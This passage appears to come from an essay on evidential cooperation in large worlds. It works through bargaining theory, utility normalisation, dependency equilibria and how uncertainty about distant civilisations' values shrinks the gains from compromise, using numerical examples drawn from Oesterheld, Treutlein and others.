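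Hedging also requires measuring the gains that EDT and CDT assign to an act in the same units. Otherwise, one can't say that the stakes are higher under EDT. This is easier than comparing two moral theories, because the agent's goals stay the same and only the method of evaluating acts changes. Still, a causal decision theorist can object that the large gain EDT assigns to her act is an accounting error, not a possible gain, and that its size is no reason to give it more weight. She may accept that she might be wrong about decision theory and still deny that she should handle this uncertainty by averaging. And if the universe contains infinitely many correlated agents, as most multiverse theories imply, the totals may be infinite, and it is unclear how to compare them.

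Higher stakes under EDT favour the collective function only if EDT recommends adopting it. An agent loses 7 by her original function when a civilisation with her values switches to Giles's compromise, and gains 2 when a civilisation with other values switches. If most of the correlated agents share her values, having more of them increases the loss, so an agent who accepts the wager should keep her original function.

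## Which collective function would leave every participant better off?

In Giles's example, the compromise is given in advance and scores 3 on every civilisation's utility function. Distant agents would each have to work out a compromise independently. The collective utility function is incomplete without weights, and some weights leave a participant worse off than if nobody had cooperated. This problem arises even if all the participants know each other's goals and resources, so this section first assumes that they do.

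### Harsanyi's theorem

Oesterheld bases the weighted sum on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every participant ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that the collective function does so too. Suppose also that the collective function respects unanimity. This means that for any two lotteries P and Q,

if E_P[*u*ᵢ] ≥ E_Q[*u*ᵢ] for every participant *i*, then E_P[*u*\*] ≥ E_Q[*u*\*].

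Harsanyi's conclusion is that the collective function must then be a weighted sum,

*u*\* = *b* + λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ,

where *b* is a constant that has no effect on decisions and no weight needs to be negative. His own proof contained a mistake, but later authors found correct ones, and Peitler and Schlag, in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024), add another.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose outcome A gives two participants utilities of 4 and 0, outcome B gives them 0 and 4, and outcome C gives them 2 each. Both participants are indifferent between C and a coin toss between A and B, so a collective function that respects unanimity must be too. It must therefore value C halfway between A and B, which rules out any bonus for equality. Applying the same reasoning to other lotteries rules out every function except weighted sums. *On the stability of utilitarian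 aggregation* (2025) shows that a function that violates unanimity only slightly is still close to a weighted sum.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify how large the weights must be. An agent could put all the weight on her own goals, because a function identical to hers never goes against a unanimous preference. Peitler and Schlag use a stricter condition, which also requires the function to prefer option P to option Q if at least one participant does and nobody prefers Q. This rules out weights of zero, but an agent could satisfy it by giving everyone else a weight of one in a million.

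The weighted sum suits agents who cannot communicate. Oesterheld shows that if each participant's utility function is additive, so is the collective function. Each agent can then maximise it in her own world without knowing what the others are doing in theirs.

### Why everyone should use the same weights

Suppose the art lover and the suffering reducer each have one unit of resources. Spending *s* units on a goal in one world adds √*s* to the utility of whoever holds that goal, so returns diminish. Each one's total utility is the sum over both worlds.

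| Weight on own goal : other's goal | Resources spent on own goal | Utility each receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 : 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 : 1 | 80% | 1.34 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 1.41 |

When each participant gives her own goal twice the weight of the other's, they use different collective functions, and both could do better. If both moved another 1% of their resources to the other's goal, each would lose about 0.006 in her own world and gain about 0.011 in the other. Such exchanges would benefit both until they weigh the two goals the same way.

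In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Johannes Treutlein proves that if utilities are additive and all agents maximise the same sum with positive weights, the outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning nobody could get more without someone else getting less. If returns diminish smoothly and two agents weigh the goals in different proportions, the outcome is not Pareto optimal. Where the available options change abruptly rather than smoothly, the outcome may still be Pareto optimal if the agents' weights differ only slightly.

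Oesterheld had argued for the same conclusion without a formal proof. Suppose two agents in symmetrical positions can each take *x* for herself or give the other *x* + ε, where ε is a small positive number. If both give, each gets *x* + ε. But if both favour themselves even slightly, both will keep *x* when ε is small enough. If each gives her own gains twice the weight of the other's, she will refuse to give the other anything less than 2*x*, so both could lose almost half of what they could have had.

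When returns diminish, agents lose less by favouring themselves. In the table, a two-to-one bias still secures more than four-fifths of the gain from an impartial compromise. The first concessions bring the smallest loss. An agent who has been spending everything on her own goal loses only 0.005 by giving up 1% of her resources, while the other gains 0.1. The Pareto argument shows that common weights are best, but how much agents lose by departing from them depends on the shape of the returns.

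### How a sincere participant can lose

Common weights make the outcome efficient, but they don't ensure that everyone gains. If all participants gave art a million times as much weight as reducing suffering, the result would be Pareto optimal, but the suffering reducer would get almost nothing.

Giving everyone a weight of 1 doesn't solve the problem, because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 changes none of her own decisions, but in an unweighted sum it makes her goals count a hundred times as much. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds to Harsanyi's theorem an impartiality condition that it makes no difference which person has which utility. The condition implies equal weights, but only after someone has decided how to compare different people's utilities.

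A common way to choose the units is range normalisation, which sets each participant's worst outcome to 0 and her best to 1. Oesterheld objects that some participants would then have no reason to take part. In his example, a millionaire and a beggar give equal weight to each other's preferences, so the millionaire spends half of her resources on the beggar's wishes and gets little in return.

Suppose the millionaire has 100 units of resources and the beggar has 1, with the same square-root returns as before. If each pursues only their own goal, the millionaire gets 10 and the beggar gets 1. Either person would get 11 if both served only that person's goal, and 0 if both ignored it, so range normalisation gives the two goals equal weight. Each person then spends half of their resources on each goal, and both get about 7.8. The millionaire ends up about 2.2 worse off than if they had acted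 alone, even though both cooperated sincerely.

Some weights would benefit both. If the millionaire's goal has a weight of 24 and the beggar's a weight of 7, each of them spends about 92% on her goal and 8% on his, and she gets about 10.6 and he gets about 3.1. Both gain if the beggar's weight is between about 9% and 46% of hers. Equal weights might still appeal to someone who, unlike the millionaire, did not yet know which of the two she would be.

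Range normalisation can also harm one of two equally powerful agents. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares most about a state of the world that is hardly ever attainable. Another agent divides all states into good and bad, and most decisions affect the chance of a good one. If an ordinary decision can change the first agent's normalised utility by 0.001 and the second's by 0.3, maximising the sum will almost always favour the second agent. The first agent may gain so little that she has no reason to accept the arrangement.

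If an agent adopts range normalisation because it benefits her, her choice is poor evidence about what agents it harms will choose, since they don't share her reason. Her choice may correlate only with the choices of others who benefit, and they may have little to offer her.

Peitler and Schlag nevertheless defend range normalisation as a general rule for combining preferences. They use an example from David Pearce in which four of five children would each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 if the fifth were left to die. A majority vote would favour the extra toys. When the comparison also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, an extra toy takes up a tiny part of each child's utility scale, and saving the fifth child gives the highest sum of normalised utilities. Peitler and Schlag prove that range normalisation follows from a few conditions, including unanimity and equal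 treatment of individuals.

Their argument concerns a benevolent planner, who can impose the result on everyone. Distant agents can each decline to take part, so a rule for them must both treat everyone alike and give each of them a reason to accept it.

Variance normalisation scales participants' utilities so that everyone's have the same variance across the possible outcomes. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord showed in 2020 that, under strong assumptions about what one doesn't know, this gives all participants equal voting power, meaning that each is equally likely to change which option comes out best. Oesterheld finds this approach promising, but Treutlein objects that it can leave a participant worse off than they would be with no deal.

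In his counterexample, two players each get 0 without a deal. If player 1 switches to her other action, she loses 1 and player 2 gains 3. Both players' utilities have the same variance across the four possible outcomes, so variance normalisation gives them equal weight. The sum is highest if player 1 switches, which leaves her with −1. She can't get more than 0 in any outcome, so no compromise could benefit her and she would have no reason to join one.

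The case of the millionaire and the beggar is a stronger counterexample because both could gain. If every division of their resources is equally likely, their utilities have the same variance, so variance normalisation again assigns equal weights. The millionaire gets 7.8 instead of 10, although other weights would have given her 10.6.

### Requiring equal gains

Oesterheld proposes to choose weights that give each participant the same expected gain. For participant *i*, the gain is

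E[*u*ᵢ | everyone adopts *u*\*] − E[*u*ᵢ | no compromise].

This still requires a common unit of utility, but a poor choice of unit matters less than in an unweighted sum. A poor choice changes how the participants share the gains, but each still gains something.

Oesterheld admits that the requirement is underspecified. Comparing full compromise with none may be the wrong test for a single agent, who decides only whether to take part herself. She might instead compare what she should expect if she cooperates with what she should expect if she defects, or compare the full compromise with one that leaves out only her. Under that last comparison, an agent whose values other participants already represent might gain nothing by joining. He suggests that gains should perhaps be proportional to the resources each value system contributes.

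There may also be no suitable weights. In one of Oesterheld's examples, three players share cake. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one cake of each. Player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and has three vanilla cakes. Player 3 likes both equally and has one strawberry cake. All three would be better off if player 1 had one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 had the other strawberry cake, and player 3 had the other two vanilla cakes.

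Maximising a weighted sum of utilities doesn't reliably lead to this division. The players' utilities grow in proportion to the amount of cake, so the sum is highest when all of each flavour goes to the player with the highest weighted utility for it. With two flavours and three players, someone gets nothing, although everyone started with some cake. If the weights produce a tie for a flavour, the sum is the same however the tied players divide it, so the sum doesn't determine who gets what.

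A tie is dangerous for agents who can't communicate, because each may choose a division that is fair only if the others choose differently. Treutlein shows that this problem disappears if returns diminish throughout, as they did with the square roots, because each agent then has only one way to contribute to a given efficient outcome. He thinks ties are unlikely in practice.

### The Nash bargaining solution

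Treutlein argues that the participants should choose an outcome that benefits everyone and then derive the weights from it. He takes the outcome from bargaining theory, which starts from a disagreement point, the utilities *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ that the participants would get with no compromise. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the achievable outcome that maximises the product of the participants' gains,

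(*x*₁ − *d*₁) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*x*ₙ − *d*ₙ),

among the outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point.

Suppose the art lover and the suffering reducer can choose between two deals, X and Y.

| Outcome | Art lover | Suffering reducer | Sum | Gains over no deal | Product of gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deal | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| X | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.1 and 0.7 | excluded |
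| Y | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.03 |

X has the highest sum of utilities, but it leaves the art lover worse off than no deal. The Nash solution is Y, the only deal from which both gain. Y is still the Nash solution if they can choose between the outcomes by lottery, because shifting any probability from Y to X lowers the product of their gains.

Measuring the art lover's utility in different units doesn't change the Nash solution. If all her numbers were ten times as large, the product for Y would be 0.3 and Y would still be the solution. But the sum would now be higher for Y than for X, at 7.5 to 5.9.

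Range normalisation depends on which outcomes define the scale. If 0 and 1 are the worst and best of all conceivable outcomes, the numbers in the table are already normalised, and X has the highest sum. If the scale covers only the three outcomes in the table, the normalised sums are 0.5 for no deal, 1 for X and 1.43 for Y. Peitler and Schlag derive both versions, from slightly different conditions.

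Once the agents have settled on Y, they can find weights under which it has the highest weighted sum. A general method is to divide 1 by each participant's gain. Here this gives 1/0.1 and 1/0.3, or weights in the ratio 3 : 1, so the collective function is

*u*\* = 3*u*₁ + *u*₂,

where *u*₁ is the art lover's function. It gives 2.0 for no deal, 2.4 for X and 2.6 for Y. These weights also satisfy Oesterheld's equal-gains requirement if one measures the gains in weighted units, since 3 × 0.1 = 1 × 0.3. For the millionaire and the beggar, the same method gives weights of about 3.5 : 1 and utilities of about 10.6 and 3.0.

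Peitler and Schlag point out that maximising any expected utility function for the whole group would not in general lead to the Nash solution. A product favours equal outcomes over a coin toss between unequal ones, a preference that Harsanyi's conditions forbid. The agents therefore use the product only to select the outcome and find the weights, and then act on the weighted sum.

Treutlein gives an example in which Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's utility grows in proportion to what they spend on her goal, while Bob's has diminishing returns. Without a deal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. Under the Nash solution, each of them spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's. Alice then gets about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8. Bob gains even though he spends most of his resources on Alice's goal, because the first units that each of them spends on his goal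 add the most to his utility.

One argument for the Nash solution is that no other solution has all of the following properties. It is efficient, leaves nobody below the disagreement point, doesn't depend on the participants' units or names, and stays the same if outcomes that nobody would have chosen become unavailable. One can question whether these are the right properties to require.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed replacing the last condition. Their solution gives each participant the same fraction of her largest possible gain. In the table, the art lover could gain at most 0.1 and the suffering reducer at most 0.7, so the solution is a lottery with a 22% chance of X and a 78% chance of Y, which gives each of them about 56% of her largest possible gain. Participants who all wanted a fair compromise could therefore disagree about which outcome is fair.

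Treutlein prefers the Nash solution, partly because he thinks other civilisations are likelier to find it. That would make it a better Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because they expect others to choose it too. He argues that its formula, a simple product, is easy to discover, and reports that his searches consistently found more than ten times as many papers linking the Nash solution to models of actual bargaining. He concedes that some of this may be because Nash is famous and proposed his solution earlier. The papers were also all written on Earth, so they are weak evidence about what other civilisations would find.

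### What counts as having no deal

In ordinary bargaining, the disagreement point is what happens if talks fail. Distant agents hold no talks, so they have to choose a baseline. The most natural choice is the outcome in which each agent pursues her own goals in her own world. With additive utilities, this is essentially the only Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no agent can do better by changing only her own action.

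Another possibility is the threat point, which Nash introduced in 1953. Each agent chooses what she would do if there were no deal, with the aim of improving her share of the deal. Suppose the suffering reducer could threaten an action that would lower the art lover's utility from 0.6 to 0.1 and his own from 0.2 to 0.1, and the art lover had no threat of her own. Measured from (0.1, 0.1), the art lover and the suffering reducer gain 0.4 and 0.8 under X (product 0.32), and 0.6 and 0.4 under Y (product 0.24), so the Nash solution is now X. The art lover gets 0.5, less than the 0.6 she would have had if they had ignored each other.

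A threat normally works because the other side hears it and gives in. Treutlein therefore thinks coercion should not matter between distant agents, who cannot threaten each other explicitly. But they cannot bargain explicitly either, and if they still settle on what bargainers would have agreed to, threats might influence that agreement. He leaves the question open. An art lover who expects the threat point to serve as the baseline would do better to keep her original utility function.

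### Groups that would do better alone

In a bargaining model, one refusal returns everyone to the disagreement point. In reality, the other civilisations could continue without the one that refused, and some might prefer to. Suppose two agents can each gain 3 by cooperating with each other. Adding a third, which has little to offer, raises the total gain to only 6.6. If the three can divide this freely, the Nash solution gives each 2.2, so the first two would do better without the third.

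A compromise is coalitionally stable if no group could make all its members better off by leaving. Game theorists call the set of such outcomes the core. Treutlein shows that the Nash solution can lie outside the core, whether the baseline is the threat point or the outcome when each agent pursues her own goals. With additive utilities, the core always contains at least one outcome if a group that leaves expects the outsiders to choose, from the strategies that are efficient for themselves, the one that is worst for the group.

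The core can be empty if a departing group expects the outsiders to pursue only their own goals. Two agents who cooperate may, for instance, give up something a third agent valued, leaving her worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In some cases, therefore, no stable compromise improves on the baseline in which everyone pursues her own goals. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against that baseline and suggests a different baseline that guarantees stability.

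For correlated agents, leaving has a further disadvantage that the core doesn't account for. A group that leaves has to expect groups elsewhere to do the same, as with rules that exclude other cooperators, and this may make its own members worse off.

### Many possible equilibria

Agents still need a reason to keep to a compromise that benefits everyone. Nash equilibrium doesn't provide one, since it treats the agents' choices as independent. A correlated equilibrium allows the choices to be correlated, but as *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025) explains, it still requires that no player could gain by departing from the recommended choices. In a prisoner's dilemma, players defect under both concepts.

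Wolfgang Spohn introduced dependency equilibria in 2003 to show how cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could be rational, according to *Dependency equilibria* (2024). Treutlein builds on the version Spohn published in 2007. A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over everyone's actions. For every agent *i* and every action *a* that she might take under this distribution,

E[*u*ᵢ | *a*] ≥ E[*u*ᵢ | *a*′] for every alternative action *a*′.

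Each agent thus evaluates her actions as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends.

In the earlier game, where each of two agents either keeps $3 or gives the other $6, suppose there is a 99% chance that both give and a 1% chance that both keep. An agent who gives should expect $6, and one who keeps should expect $3. These expectations stay the same as the 1% shrinks towards zero, so the limit, in which both certainly give, is a dependency equilibrium. The definition uses a limit because one cannot calculate the expected payoff of an action that has no chance of occurring.

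Treutlein extends a result of Spohn's to many agents who are uncertain about one another, showing that a combination of strategies is a dependency equilibrium if it gives every agent at least as much as a Nash equilibrium would. Results of this kind, which show that a very large number of outcomes can be equilibria, are known as folk theorems. To keep to such a compromise, each agent only has to believe that the others would pursue their own goals if she departed from it. She would then get no more than in the Nash equilibrium, and so no more than from the compromise.

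The Nash bargaining solution is therefore a dependency equilibrium if the baseline is that everyone pursues her own goals. But the lottery between X and Y that Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule selects is one too, and so is having no deal at all. Even X can be one, if the art lover believes that rejecting it would lead to the threatened outcome. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes the set of dependency equilibria as much larger than the set of Nash equilibria, and studies a concept in between that specifies which players' choices may depend on each other. To use this concept, distant agents would first have to know who correlates with whom.

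Agents who expect different equilibria can harm themselves even if they all mean to cooperate. If the millionaire adopts equal weights while the beggar adopts those of the Nash solution, the millionaire gets about 8.0, less than the 10 she would have had on her own. In a dependency equilibrium, all agents share beliefs about what each action implies, which prevents such mismatches. Treutlein considers this assumption too restrictive unless some mechanism, such as repeated interaction, produces these shared beliefs.

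To learn what her choice implies about the others, an agent also has to work out what a similar agent in a different situation would do, while that agent is trying to work out the same about her. How she resolves this may already commit her to a particular compromise, so Treutlein doubts that one can separate forming these beliefs from making the choice. He quotes a comment on his draft by Max Daniel, who connected this difficulty with his own doubts that ECL has practical implications for humans.

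## How much of the gain survives uncertainty about what others value?

Participants who know each other's goals and resources can work out a compromise that benefits all of them, but distant agents have to rely on probabilities. A compromise that would be worthwhile if half of them wanted something different may not be worthwhile if nearly all of them want the same thing. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* extends Treutlein's bargaining model to agents with this uncertainty.

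### A model with unknown values

The model has *n* players, each a civilisation in its own universe. Each civilisation has a type, which consists of its values and its means of serving its own and others' values. It knows its own type but not the others'. All civilisations start from the same prior probability distribution over types, and each then updates on its own type. A civilisation of type *t* then has a posterior belief *p*(*t*′ | *t*), the probability it assigns to a given other civilisation being of type *t*′.

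A civilisation's values can be evidence about the values of others. Suppose that either 85% of civilisations love art and 15% reduce suffering, or the reverse, and that both possibilities are equally likely beforehand. A civilisation that loves art should think it 85% likely that art lovers are the majority. It should therefore expect any other civilisation to share its values with a probability of 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15, or about 75%. A civilisation that reduces suffering would reach the same figure for its own values.

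Treutlein assumes that utilities add across worlds and depend only on the civilisations' types, not on which universe each of them occupies. If all civilisations of the same type act alike, the expected utility of a civilisation of type *t* is

EU(*t*) = *u*(*t* → *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × *u*(*t*′ → *t*),

where *u*(*t*′ → *t*) is the utility that a civilisation of type *t*′ produces for type *t*, and the sum runs over all types, including *t* itself. The first term is what the civilisation produces for itself at home. The rest is what it expects from the other *n* − 1 civilisations, some of which share its values.

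When there are many players, the utility each produces for itself matters little to whether cooperation is better. Treutlein gives an example with two equally likely types. A cooperator produces 2 units of utility for each type, and a defector produces 3 for its own type and nothing for the other. Suppose all players make the same choice. With two players, each gets 2 + 2 = 4 if both cooperate. If both defect, each gets 3 from itself and has an even chance of getting another 3 because the other player shares its type, for an expected 4.5. So defection is better, even though the players' decisions are perfectly correlated. With ten other players, cooperation is worth 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 and defection 3 + 10 × 1.5 = 18. Cooperation is already better with three others. With a million others, each player expects to gain half a million units from the others' cooperation and loses one unit by cooperating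 itself.

The losses in like-minded civilisations' worlds don't drop out, because their number grows along with everyone else's. Ignoring the home term, a compromise leaves a civilisation of type *t* no worse off if

Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × (gain when type *t*′ compromises) ≥ *p*(*t* | *t*) × (loss when type *t* compromises),

where the sum now covers only the types other than *t*. In other words, what it expects to gain from other types' compromising must at least equal what it expects to lose from like-minded civilisations' compromising. (The summary of Treutlein's paper prints the gains in this inequality with their signs reversed, but his later derivation gives the version above.)

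### How many like-minded agents are too many

In Giles's example with ten value systems, a like-minded civilisation that switches to the compromise lowers the score of its world from 10 to 3 by your function, while one with other values raises it from 1 to 3. If a share *s* of the agents you correlate with are like-minded, each switch is worth on average

2(1 − *s*) − 7*s* = 2 − 9*s*.

This is positive only if *s* is less than 2/9, or about 22%. Giles's assumption that all ten value systems are equally common makes *s* 10%. At 20%, each switch is worth only 0.2 instead of 1.1, and it takes 35 others to break even instead of seven. At 30%, each switch loses 0.7, so additional participants make the compromise worse. The enormous number of civilisations that made up for weak correlation in the earlier calculations then counts against cooperating.

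The gain depends on how common your values are among the agents you correlate with, which may differ from how common they are in the whole population. Treutlein shows that his formula can account for uncertainty about whether other civilisations reason superrationally if an agent multiplies the probability of each type by the probability that a civilisation of that type is a correlated cooperator. If both types are equally unlikely to cooperate, nothing changes when *n* is large enough. But suppose only a tenth of all civilisations share your values, and 60% of those correlate with you, compared with 20% of the rest. Like-minded agents then make up 0.06 out of 0.24, or 25%, of the agents you correlate with, and the compromise no longer benefits you. In this example, the benefit disappears once like-minded civilisations are more than about 2.6 times as likely as the others to correlate with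 you. DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values.

Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred reach a similar result with different numbers in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL. In their toy model, each of a million agents can either take $1 for its own values or spread $3 evenly over the values of all million. Ten thousand of the agents, including you, share your values. Your choice raises the probability that each like-minded agent chooses the same way by 0.002, and the probability that each of the others does by 0.001. If you take the $1, your values get about $21 in expectation, of which $20 comes from like-minded agents. If you spread the $3, they get about $30, nearly all of it from agents with other values.

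Treutlein's condition explains this result. Your group is 1% of the population, so it gets 3 cents from each cooperator. It gains 3 cents when an agent with other values cooperates and loses a net 97 cents when a like-minded agent does. Cooperating is therefore better only if like-minded agents make up less than 3% of the agents you correlate with, weighted by correlation strength. They count double here because your choice is stronger evidence about them, which brings their share to about 2%. If they counted about three times as much as the others, cooperating would no longer be better. Multiplying both correlations by ten would barely change the comparison, since it would raise the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

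A larger group of like-minded agents always weakens the case for compromise in Giles's example, but can strengthen it in the $3 model, where a larger group receives a larger part of each cooperator's money. In that model, a group that made up a third of the population would lose nothing by cooperating. Nguyen and Aldred therefore warn that the effect of the group's relative size depends on the model.

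In the $3 model, an agent whose values nobody else held would get $1 by defecting and about 0.3 cents by cooperating, because the benefit from others would be far too small to make the home term negligible. Treutlein has a similar reservation about his own formula. If there are about as many types as civilisations, and each type has different values, each type will include only a few civilisations however large the universe is. The situation may then resemble a game with only a few players.

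### Better compromises and inaccurate help

A compromise that requires each participant to give up little can be worthwhile even when most of the correlated agents are like-minded. If you lose *L* when a like-minded agent switches to the compromise and gain *G* when an agent with different values does, cooperation is worthwhile when the like-minded share is less than *G*/(*G* + *L*). In Giles's example, a compromise that scored 9 by everyone's function would have an *L* of 1 and a *G* of 8, so it would be worthwhile up to a like-minded share of 89%.

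Such compromises are possible when different goals are easy to combine. Nguyen and Aldred quote an example from Richard Ngo in which a society that cares above all about happiness could also give its people meaningful relationships without making them much less happy. A society that cared only about relationships would value this greatly. The 22% threshold therefore applies to one particular compromise, and an agent who wanted to use it would need to know which compromises are available as well as how many agents share her values.

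Uncertainty about values also makes the help itself less accurate. Nguyen and Aldred consider it nearly impossible for humans today to work out the exact values of an alien civilisation, though they think some broad guesses are safe, for instance that agents who think about ECL would usually rather have more resources than fewer. In Treutlein's formula, help that misses its target has the same effect as a lower probability that the helper exists. Suppose that in Giles's example, other civilisations' compromises include your values only half the time, and otherwise still score 1 by them. With a like-minded share of 10%, each switch is then worth

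0.9 × 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 × 7 = 0.2

rather than 1.1. If they include your values less than about 39% of the time, each switch makes you worse off.

You benefit from understanding what others value, not only from their understanding what you value, because agents who can tell that your help will be useless to them have no reason to cooperate. Nguyen and Aldred add that cooperating only when others know how to help you makes them more likely to adopt the same lopsided policy.

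### Why the gain can fall faster than the probability of trade

Civilisations in Giles's example must accept or reject the whole compromise. If they can choose how much to give, they can give less when a high share of agents are like-minded. Treutlein examines this case with two types of agent, whose utility grows with the square root of the resources spent on their goal, as in the previous section's example of the art lover and the suffering reducer. Here there are very many agents of each type, and each agent has one unit of resources.

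Let *p* be the probability that each agent gives to another agent's having the other goal. If everyone spends a fraction *x* of their resources on the other type's goal, an average world is worth

(1 − *p*)√(1 − *x*) + *p*√*x*

to each agent. The first part comes from like-minded agents, who now keep less for the shared goal, and the second from agents of the other type. Without trade, *x* is 0 and an average world is worth 1 − *p*. The best choice of *x* is *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), which raises the value to √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). Since the two types are in symmetrical positions, the Nash bargaining solution selects the same exchange.

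| Belief in the other type | Share of resources given away | Value without trade | Value with trade | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.707 | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.750 | 0.791 | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.900 | 0.906 | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.1% |

When the probability assigned to the other type falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the gain shrinks to less than a sixtieth of its original size. Treutlein plots the same decline and calls it a "double decrease", using Stuart Armstrong's term.

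A simpler case shows the reason for the name. Suppose that giving another agent *x* units of help lowers an agent's own utility by *x*²/2, so each additional unit lowers it by more than the last. Two agents follow the same rule, but each thinks there is only a probability *q* that the other exists and will cooperate. Each expects to gain *qx* − *x*²/2, which reaches its maximum of *q*²/2 when *x* equals *q*. If *q* falls by half, help is half as likely to arrive, and the agents also respond by giving half as much. The expected gain therefore falls to a quarter.

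With square-root returns, some exchange is always better than none, however unlikely the other type is, because the first concessions sacrifice so little. Treutlein connects this with Robin Hanson's idea of "marginal charity". But at a belief of 0.1, the best policy redirects just over 1% of one's resources, for a gain of 0.6%. Even a small effort to work out the other type's values could outweigh that gain.

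The table also implies that an agent with a belief of 0.25 should give her own goal three times as much weight as the other goal. In the previous section, agents who favoured their own goals in this way made each other worse off, but here they don't, because they all maximise the same sum of the two types' expected utilities. A suffering reducer's concessions add less to that sum, since art lovers think that suffering reducers are relatively rare.

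An agent who gets the proportions wrong can lose by cooperating. Suppose that the right belief is 0.25, but everyone assumes that both goals are equally common and splits their resources evenly. An average world is then worth 0.707 to each of them instead of 0.75, a loss of 5.7%. With the right proportions, they could have gained 5.4%. This supports Jim Buhler's view that an agent needs to know how common each set of values is, as well as what values the others have.

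### Why logarithmic returns preserve more of the gain

The double decrease depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein also considers logarithmic returns, where each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of utility. If one unit of resources is worth 0 and ten units are worth 1, then a billion units are worth 9 and a tenth of a billion are worth 8. An agent with a billion units who gives only a tenth of them to another goal thus produces eight-ninths of the utility she could produce by giving them all.

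With these returns, agents do best to give the other goal a share of resources equal to their belief in the other type, so at a belief of 0.1 they give away 10% rather than 1.2%. As the belief falls, help becomes less likely, but it is worth almost as much when it arrives.

| Belief in the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns, 100 units | Gain with logarithmic returns, a billion units |
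| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

The last column falls almost in proportion to the odds that another agent is of the other type. This rate of decline is more meaningful than the percentages themselves, which depend on the decision to count one unit of resources as zero utility. Unlike with square-root utility, there is also a probability below which trade stops. An agent with 100 units should give nothing to a type whose probability is below 1%, since that type's share would be less than one unit. For an agent with a billion units, the threshold is one in a billion.

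Treutlein links the logarithmic case to Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", a future in which almost everyone would be much better off. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Drexler (2018) argued that such a future becomes possible when new technology greatly expands what people can produce. Someone who expects a thousand times as many resources has much to lose from a fight and little to gain from a larger share. An article of the same name adds that this holds even though dividing a fixed amount of resources is a zero-sum game, provided that people understand the prospects in advance.

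Drexler's talk was about people who share a world. Whether its argument applies to distant agents depends on what those agents want. If an agent wants every culture to survive somewhere in its world, it may get most of what it wants from the first resources it receives, and its returns may be close to logarithmic. If it values each additional happy life as much as the last, its returns may not diminish at all. In the two-type model with constant returns, an average world is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*) + *px*, which falls as *x* rises whenever *p* is below one half. Agents who consider their own type more common therefore gain nothing from exchanging resources in this way. To gain, they would need something else, such as goals that are easy to combine or a world in which the other goal takes unusually few resources to achieve.

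### What the common prior contributes

These results assume that each agent considers its own type the more common one. Treutlein compares them with a case in which everyone agrees on the proportions and agents learn nothing about the others from their own type. Three quarters of civilisations are expected to have one goal and a quarter the other, again with square-root returns. To find a compromise, he uses John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1972 version of the Nash bargaining solution, which weights each type's gain by its prior probability. One reason for this weighting is that relabelling one type as two with identical values and options doesn't change the result.

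Under this compromise, everyone spends about 85% of their resources on the more common goal and 15% on the rarer one. The common type gains about 23% and the rare type about 55%. The common type assigns the other type a probability of 0.25, as in the second row of the tables, where it gained only 5.4%. So trade suffers much less when one type is rare than when each type believes the other is rare. When everyone agrees on the proportions, the rare type expects to gain much more from the common type's help than it loses through its own concessions.

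The calculations assume that each agent knows what the others believe. Since everyone shares the prior, an art lover can work out what a suffering reducer thinks about art lovers, and both arrive at the same exchange. Suppose instead that suffering reducers think half of all agents are art lovers, while art lovers think only a tenth are suffering reducers, and each side wrongly assumes that the other agrees with it. The suffering reducers then give away half of their resources and the art lovers give away 1.2%. By the suffering reducers' estimate of the proportions, the value of an average world to them falls from 0.5 without trade to 0.41, a loss of about 18%. The art lovers, by their own estimate, gain about 7%. The suffering reducers would have done better to keep their original utility function, even though nobody defected.

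Treutlein regards the common prior as a good starting point, but writes that relaxing it might reduce the gains from ECL further or break the analysis completely. His figures also leave out uncertainty about which compromise the others will choose, so they describe what agents could gain if they had already solved the coordination problem.

If an agent's utilities are additive, she can count 2 for each switch by one type and −7 for each switch by another, however many have already switched. The 22% threshold depends on this, so it doesn't apply to an agent who cares little about art beyond the first thousand worlds.

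Calculating that threshold does not itself require a common prior. An agent with additive values can use her own beliefs, as long as her estimates of the correlations account for how civilisations with different beliefs may expect to lose from the compromise and refuse it. She also needs to estimate how many of the agents she correlates with share her values.

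## Are the agents one correlates with likely to have different values?

ECL requires agents who reason alike but have different values. In Giles's example, cooperation stops being worthwhile once agents who share one's values make up about 22% of the agents one correlates with. Nobody can count distant agents, so any estimate of this share has to come from an argument about why two minds that have never been in contact would make similar decisions.

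### The case for independence

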